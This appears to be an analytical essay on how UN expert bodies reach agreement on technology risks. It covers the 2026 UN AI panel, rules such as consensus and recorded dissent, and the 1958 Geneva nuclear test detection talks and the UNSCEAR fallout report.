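# Can United Nations Expert Panels Agree on Technology Risks? The Record on Nuclear, Climate and Cyber Issues, and the Panel on AI

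## What UN expert bodies are and how they work

A UN expert body is a group of people the United Nations asks to study a question and report to governments. Since the 1950s, governments have turned to such groups over nuclear tests, radiation, climate change, the running of the internet, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The groups have almost no power of their own and cannot make law, inspect laboratories or fine companies. At best, they produce a text that governments that distrust one another will all accept as a starting point, and sometimes they fail to do so.

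The newest of these bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI panel). The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It plans a fuller one for 2027, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

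Governments disagreed over the AI panel before it had written anything. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, meaning that nobody formally objected. But when the Assembly came to appoint the members, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported.

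Governments split differently in November 2026, over a Russian draft resolution on support for the panel and for the yearly UN meeting that discusses its findings. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant counted 42 abstentions in *Зампостпреда при ООН* and expected the full Assembly to take up the draft in December. Canada, Norway and Switzerland voted no, although in February they had joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Mexico voted yes but asked the others to respect the mandates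 that the Assembly had already given.

### The kinds of body

Members of an **expert panel** serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their government, even if it nominated them. The UN AI panel works this way, as did the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that advised the Secretary-General on policy in 2023 and 2024 and proposed creating the present panel.

Governments name the members of a **Group of Governmental Experts**, who in practice negotiate for them. The group is usually small, and only some states have a seat. Its report is closer to a diplomatic communiqué than to a review of research. An **Open-ended Working Group** is also a negotiation, but any member state may join. "Open-ended" refers to the group's membership, not to how long it lasts.

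The fourth kind is the **intergovernmental panel with a plenary**, a standing assembly of member states that oversees the scientists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best known, and a sister body, IPBES, covers biodiversity. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while the experts assess the evidence and write the reports.

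Any of these can also be a **multistakeholder body**, one that includes companies, civil society, academics or engineers alongside people from government. The term describes who takes part and doesn't specify how the body makes decisions. The UN AI panel is a borderline case. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies, but they serve as individuals and their employers have no seat.

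Some bodies work differently from what their names suggest. The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, for instance, is open to every state that has joined the treaty under which it meets, so it works much like an Open-ended Working Group.

| Body | Period | Size and seats | Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts on detecting nuclear tests | 1950s | A small group of scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs | Agreement of both sides | A joint design for a monitoring network |
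| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation | Since the 1950s | Scientists representing a limited list of states | Consensus | Periodic assessments of radiation and its effects |
| IPCC | Since the 1980s | A plenary of governments; scientists as authors | Consensus | An assessment every six to seven years |
| Working Group on Internet Governance | 2000s | A mixed group from governments, companies and civil society | Common text, with options where members differed | A working definition of internet governance |
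| Groups of Governmental Experts on cyber operations | 2000s to 2020s | Experts named by a limited number of states | Consensus | Agreed reports from some groups, none from others |
| Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons | Since the 2010s | Any state party to the parent treaty | Consensus | Guiding principles, no treaty |
| Open-ended Working Groups on cyber operations | 2010s to 2020s | Any UN member state | Consensus | Agreed reports |
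| UN AI panel | Since 2026 | 40 individuals | Broad consensus among members | A preliminary report and a first thematic brief |

### From resolution to report

A UN expert body begins with a mandate that governments negotiate. For a General Assembly body, the mandate is a resolution that sets the subject, what the experts must produce and by when, and which topics they must leave out. The UN AI panel must give the Assembly an annual report and may add thematic briefs, but military AI is outside its remit, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

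Negotiators can also reach agreement by leaving things out. Oweke recounts that governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the rules of procedure would be written. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary writes those rules, including those on conflicts of interest and report approval, but on the AI panel the job fell to the experts. In February, the British delegate urged them to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish their decisions.

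The next step is to choose the members. Governments sometimes name their own, as they do for a Group of Governmental Experts. For the AI panel, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a state could not vote against a single name. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of its Russian expert, who, the Ukrainian delegate said, had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United States complained that the selection had not been transparent. Governments have a strong reason to contest appointments to an expert panel because they do not take part in the drafting.

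Scientific bodies rarely do new research. To draft a report, members split into working groups, read what others have published and summarise it, with help from a secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the work. The UN's technology office coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, which has staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO and does not direct the scientific work. In the negotiating groups, the chair usually writes a draft, collects objections and revises it.

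The bodies differ most in who may object to a draft. In the IPCC, governments comment on drafts and then approve the summary line by line. In a Group of Governmental Experts that works by consensus, one government's expert can block the whole report. No UN organ reviews or approves the AI panel's findings, so only the panel's members can block a sentence. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that findings needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

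While the resolution was still under negotiation, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested an intermediate design, with a council of 40 states above the experts. Any one of those states could have added a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would have taken two-thirds of them. The design is attractive because it lets a state record its objection without giving it a veto. Governments did not take up the idea.

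Finally, the expert body delivers its report. The High-Level Advisory Body reported to the Secretary-General. The AI panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society at the centre of the November dispute. Participants do not have to act on the panel's findings, but the meeting does determine the panel's timetable. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) list among their concerns that the panel must deliver on a political calendar it does not control.

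### Agreement on what?

People who say that a panel "reached agreement" may mean that its members agree on the facts, on how serious a risk is, or on what to do about it. Members can easily agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. For example, the AI panel's preliminary report found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A delegate could accept both numbers but see no danger in them, or see a grave danger but oppose every proposed remedy.

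The distinction is an old one in the regulation of chemicals and health hazards. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) repeated the US body's advice from ten years earlier that agencies should keep the assessment of a risk clearly apart from the choice of what to do about it. But it also acknowledged that both scientific findings and policy judgments go into a risk assessment. Calling a risk serious requires first deciding how to weigh a rare disaster against a common nuisance, and whose losses count.

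McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, takes this much further and argues that the questions before the AI panel are fundamentally political, including what counts as a risk or an opportunity. This seems right for questions of seriousness and remedies, but less so for questions of fact. Even McNeil accepts the panel's evidence that a few firms and countries dominate AI. McNeil instead disputes the proposed remedy of spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, arguing that it would depend on investment from the same firms and so increase their dominance.

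Uncertainty widens the gap. The panel described a problem that later sections call the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to act well, but firm proof of a harm may arrive only after it is too late to prevent it. Two governments could agree on what uncertain evidence shows and still respond differently, one waiting for proof and the other regulating at once. More research might eventually settle the facts, but each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

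The AI panel's analysis is officially meant to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so that it informs decisions without recommending any. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. According to The National, the preliminary report urges governments to strengthen international cooperation and invest in technical expertise, which is mild advice. On the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", which is much stronger advice but not a finding of the panel.

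When the United States voted against the panel in February, the panel had not yet produced any findings. The United States objected to the UN's competence and to how the UN had chosen the members. Neither its vote nor the 117 votes in favor show whether these governments agree on the dangers of AI.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) proposed that scientific advice must pass three tests for decision makers to use it. The same researchers developed the idea in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Advice is credible if its users think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant (the papers use "salient") if it bears on a choice those users face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process was unbiased and took account of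 their interests and circumstances. Others have since applied the tests to UN bodies. For example, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses them with "quality" in place of credibility.

All three are judgements by an audience, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. When audiences cannot check the science, they also judge credibility by who took part and which organisation stood behind the work. This matters for AI because the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

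Doing well on two of the tests does not make up for failing the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, largely ignored because it addressed questions that did not interest them. The founders of the IPCC put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries began to ask why so few of the scientists were theirs.

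Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but the science may look influenced by politics. If scientists exclude the officials, they protect their credibility but may answer questions nobody needs answered. Inviting more participants makes the process fairer but can make the question too vague to be useful to anyone.

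This trade-off came up in the talks on the AI panel. According to Oweke, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a limited link to the panel, for guidance on administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the developing countries were worried about relevance and legitimacy, and the Global North about credibility. Both worries were reasonable. The IPCC gives governments a much larger role, and Oweke notes that, as a result, its reports take years and approving them has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

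Sometimes all three improve together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers told scientists what they wanted to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal hydrologists built the model and put it through peer review, and local technicians supplied readings from the wells. A district manager and a farm adviser carried messages between the groups, and each answered to several of them. In parts of Texas, which had no such go-betweens, local managers were ready to restrict pumping by the late 1990s but had no model that would convince their constituents.

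It is uncertain how far this applies to the UN. Cash and colleagues drew their cases from water management, seasonal climate forecasts, agricultural research and fisheries, and they had not found a formula for striking the balance. Nebraska's farmers also had good reason to want an accurate model, because they lived off the aquifer. A government that expects to lose money or military advantage because of a finding may not have the same interest in accuracy. Cash and colleagues quote related research describing how opponents of an assessment's implications play up uncertainty and scientific disagreement to damage its credibility.

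## What counts as consensus, and what each rule costs

An opponent with a seat on the body can influence the report as well as criticise it once it is finished. How much influence it has depends on the rule the group uses to agree on its text. UN bodies use the seven rules below, often in combination.

| Rule | When the text goes forward | What a member who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone actively agrees | Stop the text |
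| No formal objection (UN consensus) | Nobody objects when the chair proposes adoption | Object and end the consensus, or state reservations and let the text pass |
| Broad consensus | Members generally agree, with no fixed threshold | Argue, then rely on a disclaimer that nobody endorses every point |
| Majority vote | More than half, or sometimes two-thirds, vote yes | Vote no and lose |
| Chair's summary | The chair decides to issue it | Disown it |
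| List of options | Members agree on which alternatives to print | Get a preferred version printed beside the others |
| Recorded dissent | The other members accept the text | Add a footnote or statement |

### Silence as consent

UN lawyers have found no authoritative definition of consensus, but in practice it means adopting a text without a vote when no delegation formally objects. It differs from unanimity, which strictly speaking is a vote in which nobody votes no, though some may abstain. The lawyers have had to explain the difference more than once, and the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), collected their opinions in a note on the commission's working methods. Under consensus, a delegation can dislike a text, put its reservations on record and still let it pass. In 1987, France let the commission send a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General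 Assembly, but asked it to record in full a French statement about the draft's shortcomings.

Governments have disagreed over these terms. In 1973 the commission's report described a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous. African members protested in another UN body that one paragraph had not even had consensus, because they had reserved their position on it. They were wrong by the lawyers' definition, since a reservation does not prevent consensus, but they had good reason to worry about how outsiders would read "unanimously".

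A formal objection ends the consensus but usually not the proposal, because in most UN bodies any member can insist on a vote, and the majority then decides. A single member can block a text only where the rules require consensus, as in the cyber groups. There it can, in a phrase that UNCITRAL repeats, "hold the others to ransom".

Some members have more power to object than others. In *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, Krick (2017) notes that the chair usually closes the discussion by announcing that the group has agreed, and can decide whether a frown or a mutter counts as dissent. Anyone who presses for a vote while others are still seeking a compromise risks losing their goodwill in later negotiations. Krick therefore expects only newcomers, outsiders, the very bold and the very powerful to try it. Support for a consensus can range from enthusiasm to a decision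 not to make trouble, and readers cannot tell which from the agreed text.

Groups also avoid votes that their rules permit. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reproduces counts from a database of international environmental agreements. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper and 79 per cent of those used in practice. By 2007 the trade law commission had held one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about when its secretariat should move to Vienna.

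### Agreement with exceptions

Broad consensus is looser still. The UN AI panel claims broad consensus for its work in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and adds that members need not endorse every point. The High-Level Advisory Body had included the same qualification in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but called its agreement a "majority consensus". Readers can't work out from either phrase how many members disagreed, or with what.

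None of these rules measures scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines it as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A panel can agree even when its field does not. It can agree unanimously that the field is divided, which may be the most useful thing it has to report. It can also agree on a sentence that much of the field would dispute, if the panel includes none of the doubters.

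When a group cannot agree on one text, it can print several. In 1972 the trade law commission put the disputed provisions of a draft convention in square brackets and left the choice to a diplomatic conference. The chair can also publish a summary on their own authority. It can be franker than anything the members would sign, but a government that dislikes the summary can truthfully say it never accepted it.

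A panel that records dissent publishes a single text and notes the disagreement in it. Under the procedures in IPCC (1998), governments and authors must make every effort to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, they explain the differing views and record them on request. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a talk by the IPCC's chair, gives an example from 2007. The summary on cutting emissions included an estimate that nuclear power could supply 18 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030 at certain carbon prices, with the footnote "Austria could not agree with this statement." Readers can see both the estimate and who objected to it. However, IPCC members rarely use their right to issue a formal minority report, according to *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022).

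### The arithmetic of agreement

A simple model shows why large groups find full agreement hard. Suppose that each of n members independently accepts a given sentence with probability p. The chance that all of them accept it is pⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.98, so each member objects to one sentence in fifty. All members of a 15-person group then accept a given sentence about 74 per cent of the time, and all members of a 25-person group about 60 per cent. For 40 members, the size of the UN AI panel, the figure is 45 per cent, so a group that size would lose more than half of its draft. For all 193 UN member states, it is 2 per cent.

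If up to four of the 40 members may dissent, the chance that a sentence is approved rises from 45 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. On average, fewer than one member objects to any given sentence, so it is very rare for five or more to object.

The model is wrong in at least three ways. First, members do not decide independently. Diplomats consult their allies, and scientists from the same discipline have read the same papers. If the 40 members form six blocs and each bloc acts as one, there are only six separate decisions, and the chance that everyone accepts is 0.98⁶, or about 89 per cent. This helps to explain how 193 governments can agree. But blocs also make it useless to allow four dissenters. Each bloc has six or seven members, so a single dissenting bloc exceeds the limit and the chance stays at 89 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, which allows 13 dissenters, the sentence would survive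 the objection of any one bloc and pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

Second, drafters raise p by rewording a sentence until fewer members object to it. If 40 members decide independently, raising p from 0.98 to 0.995 increases the chance of full agreement from 45 to 82 per cent.

Third, some members are much harder to satisfy than others. If 39 members each accept with probability 0.98 and the last one with probability 0.5, the chance that all accept falls to 23 per cent. No matter how members coordinate, that chance cannot exceed the chance that the most reluctant member accepts, so drafters have a strong incentive to write text that member will accept.

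### Ways out of deadlock

A group that cannot agree on a sentence can drop it, weaken it or loosen the rule.

Dropping a disputed finding is the quickest option, but readers won't know that it was ever there. The gap could mean that the experts found no evidence, that they never looked, or that one of them objected. The omissions also aren't random, because disputed findings are dropped first. De Pryck and Hulme describe a case from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that its projections of sea-level rise were too low because the scientists who wrote it, needing consensus, had discounted new and uncertain research on how ice sheets move. Coastal planners have to consider the worst plausible case, which was where the experts disagreed most.

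Weakening a sentence keeps the subject in the report but makes the claim less precise. Skea gives an example where a footnote did this. An IPCC report on the impacts of climate change referred to "balanced diets", which a footnote explained as featuring plant-based foods and animal products from sustainable, low-emission systems. A vegetarian campaigner and a cattle-exporting country could both accept this wording, but it leaves unclear how much meat is too much. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement, because each side interprets it in its own way.

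Some hedging is accurate. If the evidence supports only "may", a member who objects to "will" improves the report. But readers cannot tell from the final text alone whether a cautious word came from the evidence or from a bargain between members.

A looser rule lets a panel keep strong wording, but readers can no longer assume that everyone accepted it. The Arms Trade Treaty is an example, though it is a treaty and not a scientific finding. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. According to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

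An expert panel that tolerates dissent runs a different risk, because the number of members who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is right. If only four of 40 members know much about a subject, a rule that allows four dissenters lets the other 36 overrule them. A panel can reduce this risk by using different rules at different stages. Morse and colleagues proposed that the AI panel's working groups approve their own reports by a two-thirds majority. The experts writing the annual report would need consensus, but they would also include every credible position. They would then have to agree only that a view is credible, which is much easier than agreeing that it is correct.

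### The lowest common denominator

Critics of consensus often say that it produces the lowest common denominator. The political scientist Arild Underdal turned this into a "law of the least ambitious program". If all the important parties must agree, and they judge a measure only on its merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. The most reluctant member sets the same limit in the model.

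Hovi and Sprinz accept the logic but show that it often fails to apply. Parties do not always judge a measure only on its merits. In the 1980s Britain was the most reluctant member in European talks on pollution from large power plants, where every government had a veto. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it gave way. The outcome also depends on what happens if talks fail. If an existing agreement continues, the member that likes it most can block changes, as with France and European farm subsidies. The same could happen in a body that updates its reports from the previous text, where a strong sentence would be hard to add but also hard to remove later.

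The critics quoted by De Pryck and Hulme also complain that the pressure to speak with one voice makes experts agree too early. Some want scientific panels to vote. Others prefer expert elicitation, in which each expert separately gives a judgement, often as a probability, and readers see the whole spread. De Pryck and Hulme conclude that methods like these, together with minority reports, may be the only way for the IPCC to remain authoritative. They are probably right where experts disagree about the size of a danger, as they do over sea levels. But publishing the spread also lets a government pick out the expert it likes best.

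Defenders of consensus reply that a finding means more when rivals have accepted it. The reasoning is sound, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a rival government, which would lose money if a finding were true, would accept it 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A friendly government might accept it 95 per cent of the time if true and 80 per cent if false. A reader who first thinks the finding equally likely to be true or false should be about 86 per cent confident in it after learning that the rival accepts it, but only 54 per cent confident after learning that the friend does. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a member is to accept a true finding than a false one.

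The philosopher Boaz Miller reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As De Pryck and Hulme summarise it, agreement is a sign of knowledge when the people who agree share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people are socially diverse. Forty experts with the same training and the same employers would fail the last condition even if they all agreed.

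The reply works best for specific claims that some participants had reason to oppose. A rival's agreement is worth nothing if the sentence is so empty that it would accept it whether or not it was true, and not much if it agreed in return for a concession elsewhere. The IPCC has agreed on some specific claims of this contested kind. In 1995 it reported that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by its sixth assessment, in the early 2020s, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Governments with large oil industries took part throughout. On that question, at least, the need for consensus did not keep the wording weak once the evidence was strong.

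An agreed text is therefore a better guide to what is well established than to how bad things could get. Maria Ressa made a similar point at a United Nations briefing, where she called the AI panel's first report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." The process also removes disputed good news, so the report may understate AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

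## Setting a narrow question: expert groups on nuclear testing and radiation

Agreement among experts also depends on what governments ask them. Governments often leave the subject most likely to divide them out of the mandate, as the General Assembly did with military AI when it set the UN AI panel's remit. In 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs worked on three nuclear questions, with very different results. They agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, and they agreed on much of the science of fallout but not on whether to call for an end to tests. The two sides could not even agree on what to study about preventing a surprise attack.

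### Seven weeks in Geneva

In 1954 a 15-megaton US test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. By then many doctors and biologists were warning about fallout, and both superpowers were soon willing to discuss a ban on testing. But the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, because it feared that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted the controls first, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret.

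An ambiguous sentence helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into early talks on a comprehensive test-ban treaty (CTBT), according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). When President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused on the grounds that a ban was a political matter. Eisenhower tried again, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would settle the details, whereas the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether anyone could police a ban at all. The conference's official title referred only to a "possible agreement", so the United States could attend without promising to stop testing.

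The experts met from 1 July to 21 August in the UN's Geneva offices, although the UN did not sponsor the conference. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent one joint delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. In practice, only two parties had to agree. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, that the three smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared.

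The Soviets spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way. The experts then discussed the detection methods one at a time and agreed on each before they tried to design a network.

The Soviets calculated from theory that listening posts could detect sound waves from explosions at long range. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 recordings of real tests and showed that the practical range was much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with small changes. They did not always accept data so readily. Semenov, a Soviet Nobel laureate, once amused the Western scientists by saying that their evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.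 The Soviets also opposed using aircraft to collect radioactive debris for weeks, which Scoville attributed to fear of spying. They finally agreed to flights by a country's own planes with foreign observers on board.

Underground tests were the hardest problem. Radioactive debris from a deep explosion stays in the ground, so distant observers can detect the explosion only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. To apply this method, the experts wanted clear signals from at least five stations. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton US test called Rainier, in September 1957.

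At Soviet insistence, the experts first tried to design a network that could identify explosions as small as one kiloton. The Western scientists calculated that this would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed about 100. Neither side would accept the other's figure, so William Penney, the head of the British team, suggested a network that would work well for explosions of five kilotons or more. This needed 160 to 170 land posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western number, along with about ten ships.

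The two sides reached agreement without either giving up its view of the science. They changed the yield in the question from one kiloton to five, and the gap between their answers shrank from about 550 stations to about 35. They could do this because the question contained a number, which was easier to adjust than anything in a question such as "Is an adequate control system feasible?"

The network would fail to identify an estimated 20 to 100 seismic events a year of five kilotons or more, and everyone accepted that inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. But the experts did not settle who would send them. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

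Scoville considered the overflights, the 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection major Soviet concessions, and concluded that the Soviets had no plans to cheat. Critics in the United States thought the Soviets had manoeuvred the Americans into a test ban. The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured continued testing, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. This was only partly true. They had argued at length about whether a tester could shield an explosion to suppress its radio signal, and the Western scientists had warned that a country could falsify its seismic records. But their estimates for underground tests did not allow for attempts to muffle the explosion.

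### New measurements

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations on a ban. The talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the diplomats argued over an agenda for three weeks before going on without one. They also disagreed over the word "discontinuance" in the title of the talks. The Soviets understood it as a permanent end to testing and the West as a suspension.

That same month, the United States had set off a series of underground explosions in Nevada called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the chief US negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results had undermined the experts' figures. The explosions had produced weaker seismic signals than scientists had expected from Rainier. A five-kiloton bomb would therefore look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans now thought that 10 to 15 times as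 many earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size. The first movement of the ground was also harder to read. They estimated that the network agreed in Geneva would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

James Fisk, who had led the US scientists in Geneva, told US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviets refused to consider the new data, saying that the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified in Geneva. The objection was weak, but their suspicion was understandable, because the data came from US tests on US territory and arrived just after the two sides had reached a deal that many in Washington disliked.

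Matters got worse when Albert Latter, of the US research organisation RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get round it.

Scientists from both sides could still agree on other subjects. In 1959, American, British and Soviet experts took less than three weeks to recommend ways of detecting tests in space, including five or six satellites, Time reported. But a second working group, which met late that year to examine the underground data, failed to agree. Some of the Soviet criticism was sound. Fewer than 30 of the stations that had recorded the two most useful explosions were calibrated well enough to measure their size. The sides also disagreed about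 whether the average should include stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the seismic waves. The Americans included them, which made the explosions look smaller, and the Soviets wanted to leave them out.

The group then had to propose criteria for sending inspectors. The Soviets wanted inspections only where there were positive signs of an explosion. The Western scientists replied that no such signs existed and proposed criteria that the Soviets said would open most recorded events to inspection. This dispute raised the political question that the experts had avoided in 1958. The group could not write a joint statement, so it issued an account of its proceedings with four annexes. One listed agreed technical improvements, and the other three gave the separate views of the Soviets, the British and the Americans.

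Both sides had underestimated how much they could eventually learn. Richards and Zavales compare later findings with the 1959 congressional testimony of Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, who estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number was close to zero.

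Part of the error lay in the conversion from seismic magnitude to explosive power. In 1959 Romney apparently used the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula is about 19 kilotons. Later research gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for the Nevada test site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet site, where the geology is different. With these formulas, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet site. The proposed limit would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the United States, though neither side knew it.

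The 1958 experts had therefore been too pessimistic, and the new data that broke up their agreement moved the estimate further from the truth. The Americans were not necessarily wrong to report the data, but the experts were generalizing about the world from a handful of explosions in one desert. Their figures needed wide margins of error, but the negotiators had treated them as settled.

The dispute did lead to funding for the research that eventually resolved it. US support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. After Hardtack, a government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismic monitoring, and Congress provided money on that scale. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations.

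The better data came too late to shape the treaty. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. The Soviets had said since 1959 that the number was a political matter, so better measurements were unlikely to produce agreement. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

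### Fallout and surprise attack

The General Assembly had already assigned the study of testing's health effects to a separate body. In December 1955 it created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with scientists from 15 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It asked the committee to collect and assess reports on radiation levels and the effects of radiation on people and their environment, but did not ask for advice on what to do about nuclear tests.

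In its first full report, in 1958, the committee found that fallout added only a little to the radiation people receive from natural sources, but that it reached the whole world. It concluded that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic damage. Scientists did not know whether small doses also caused leukaemia, so the committee made one set of estimates that assumed a safe threshold and another that did not.

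The Soviet delegation wanted the report to call for an immediate end to tests. Most of the other members thought this went beyond the committee's job. The final text says that any reduction in exposure would benefit human health, and gives as examples avoiding unnecessary medical exposure and ending contamination from nuclear explosions. It adds that decisions on controlling these sources lie outside the committee's work. Readers could easily see what this implied for nuclear tests, but no government had to sign a demand to end them. Members still argued over policy, but the narrow mandate gave the majority a reason to end the argument without disputing the science.

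The conference on surprise attack, which opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 with five countries from each bloc, had no such limit. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of the weapons an attacker would use, such as bombers and missiles, and of how observers could watch them. The Soviet side wanted to discuss inspection together with disarmament in Europe, including cuts in foreign troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in both parts of Germany. Each side presented papers on its own subject. The conference broke up on 18 December without agreed conclusions, and the governments never reconvened it.

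The two Geneva conferences took place within six months of each other and involved most of the same governments. The difference in their questions is the obvious explanation for their different results, but it may not be the only one. A network for detecting tests would have revealed something about each side's weapons research, while a system for watching bombers and missiles would have shown each side where the other kept its forces. Governments may be able to set a narrow question only when they are willing to accept what the answer would reveal.

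### Twenty years of practice

The experts still met occasionally in Geneva after 1963. After a session in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a former member's account of what came of the idea.

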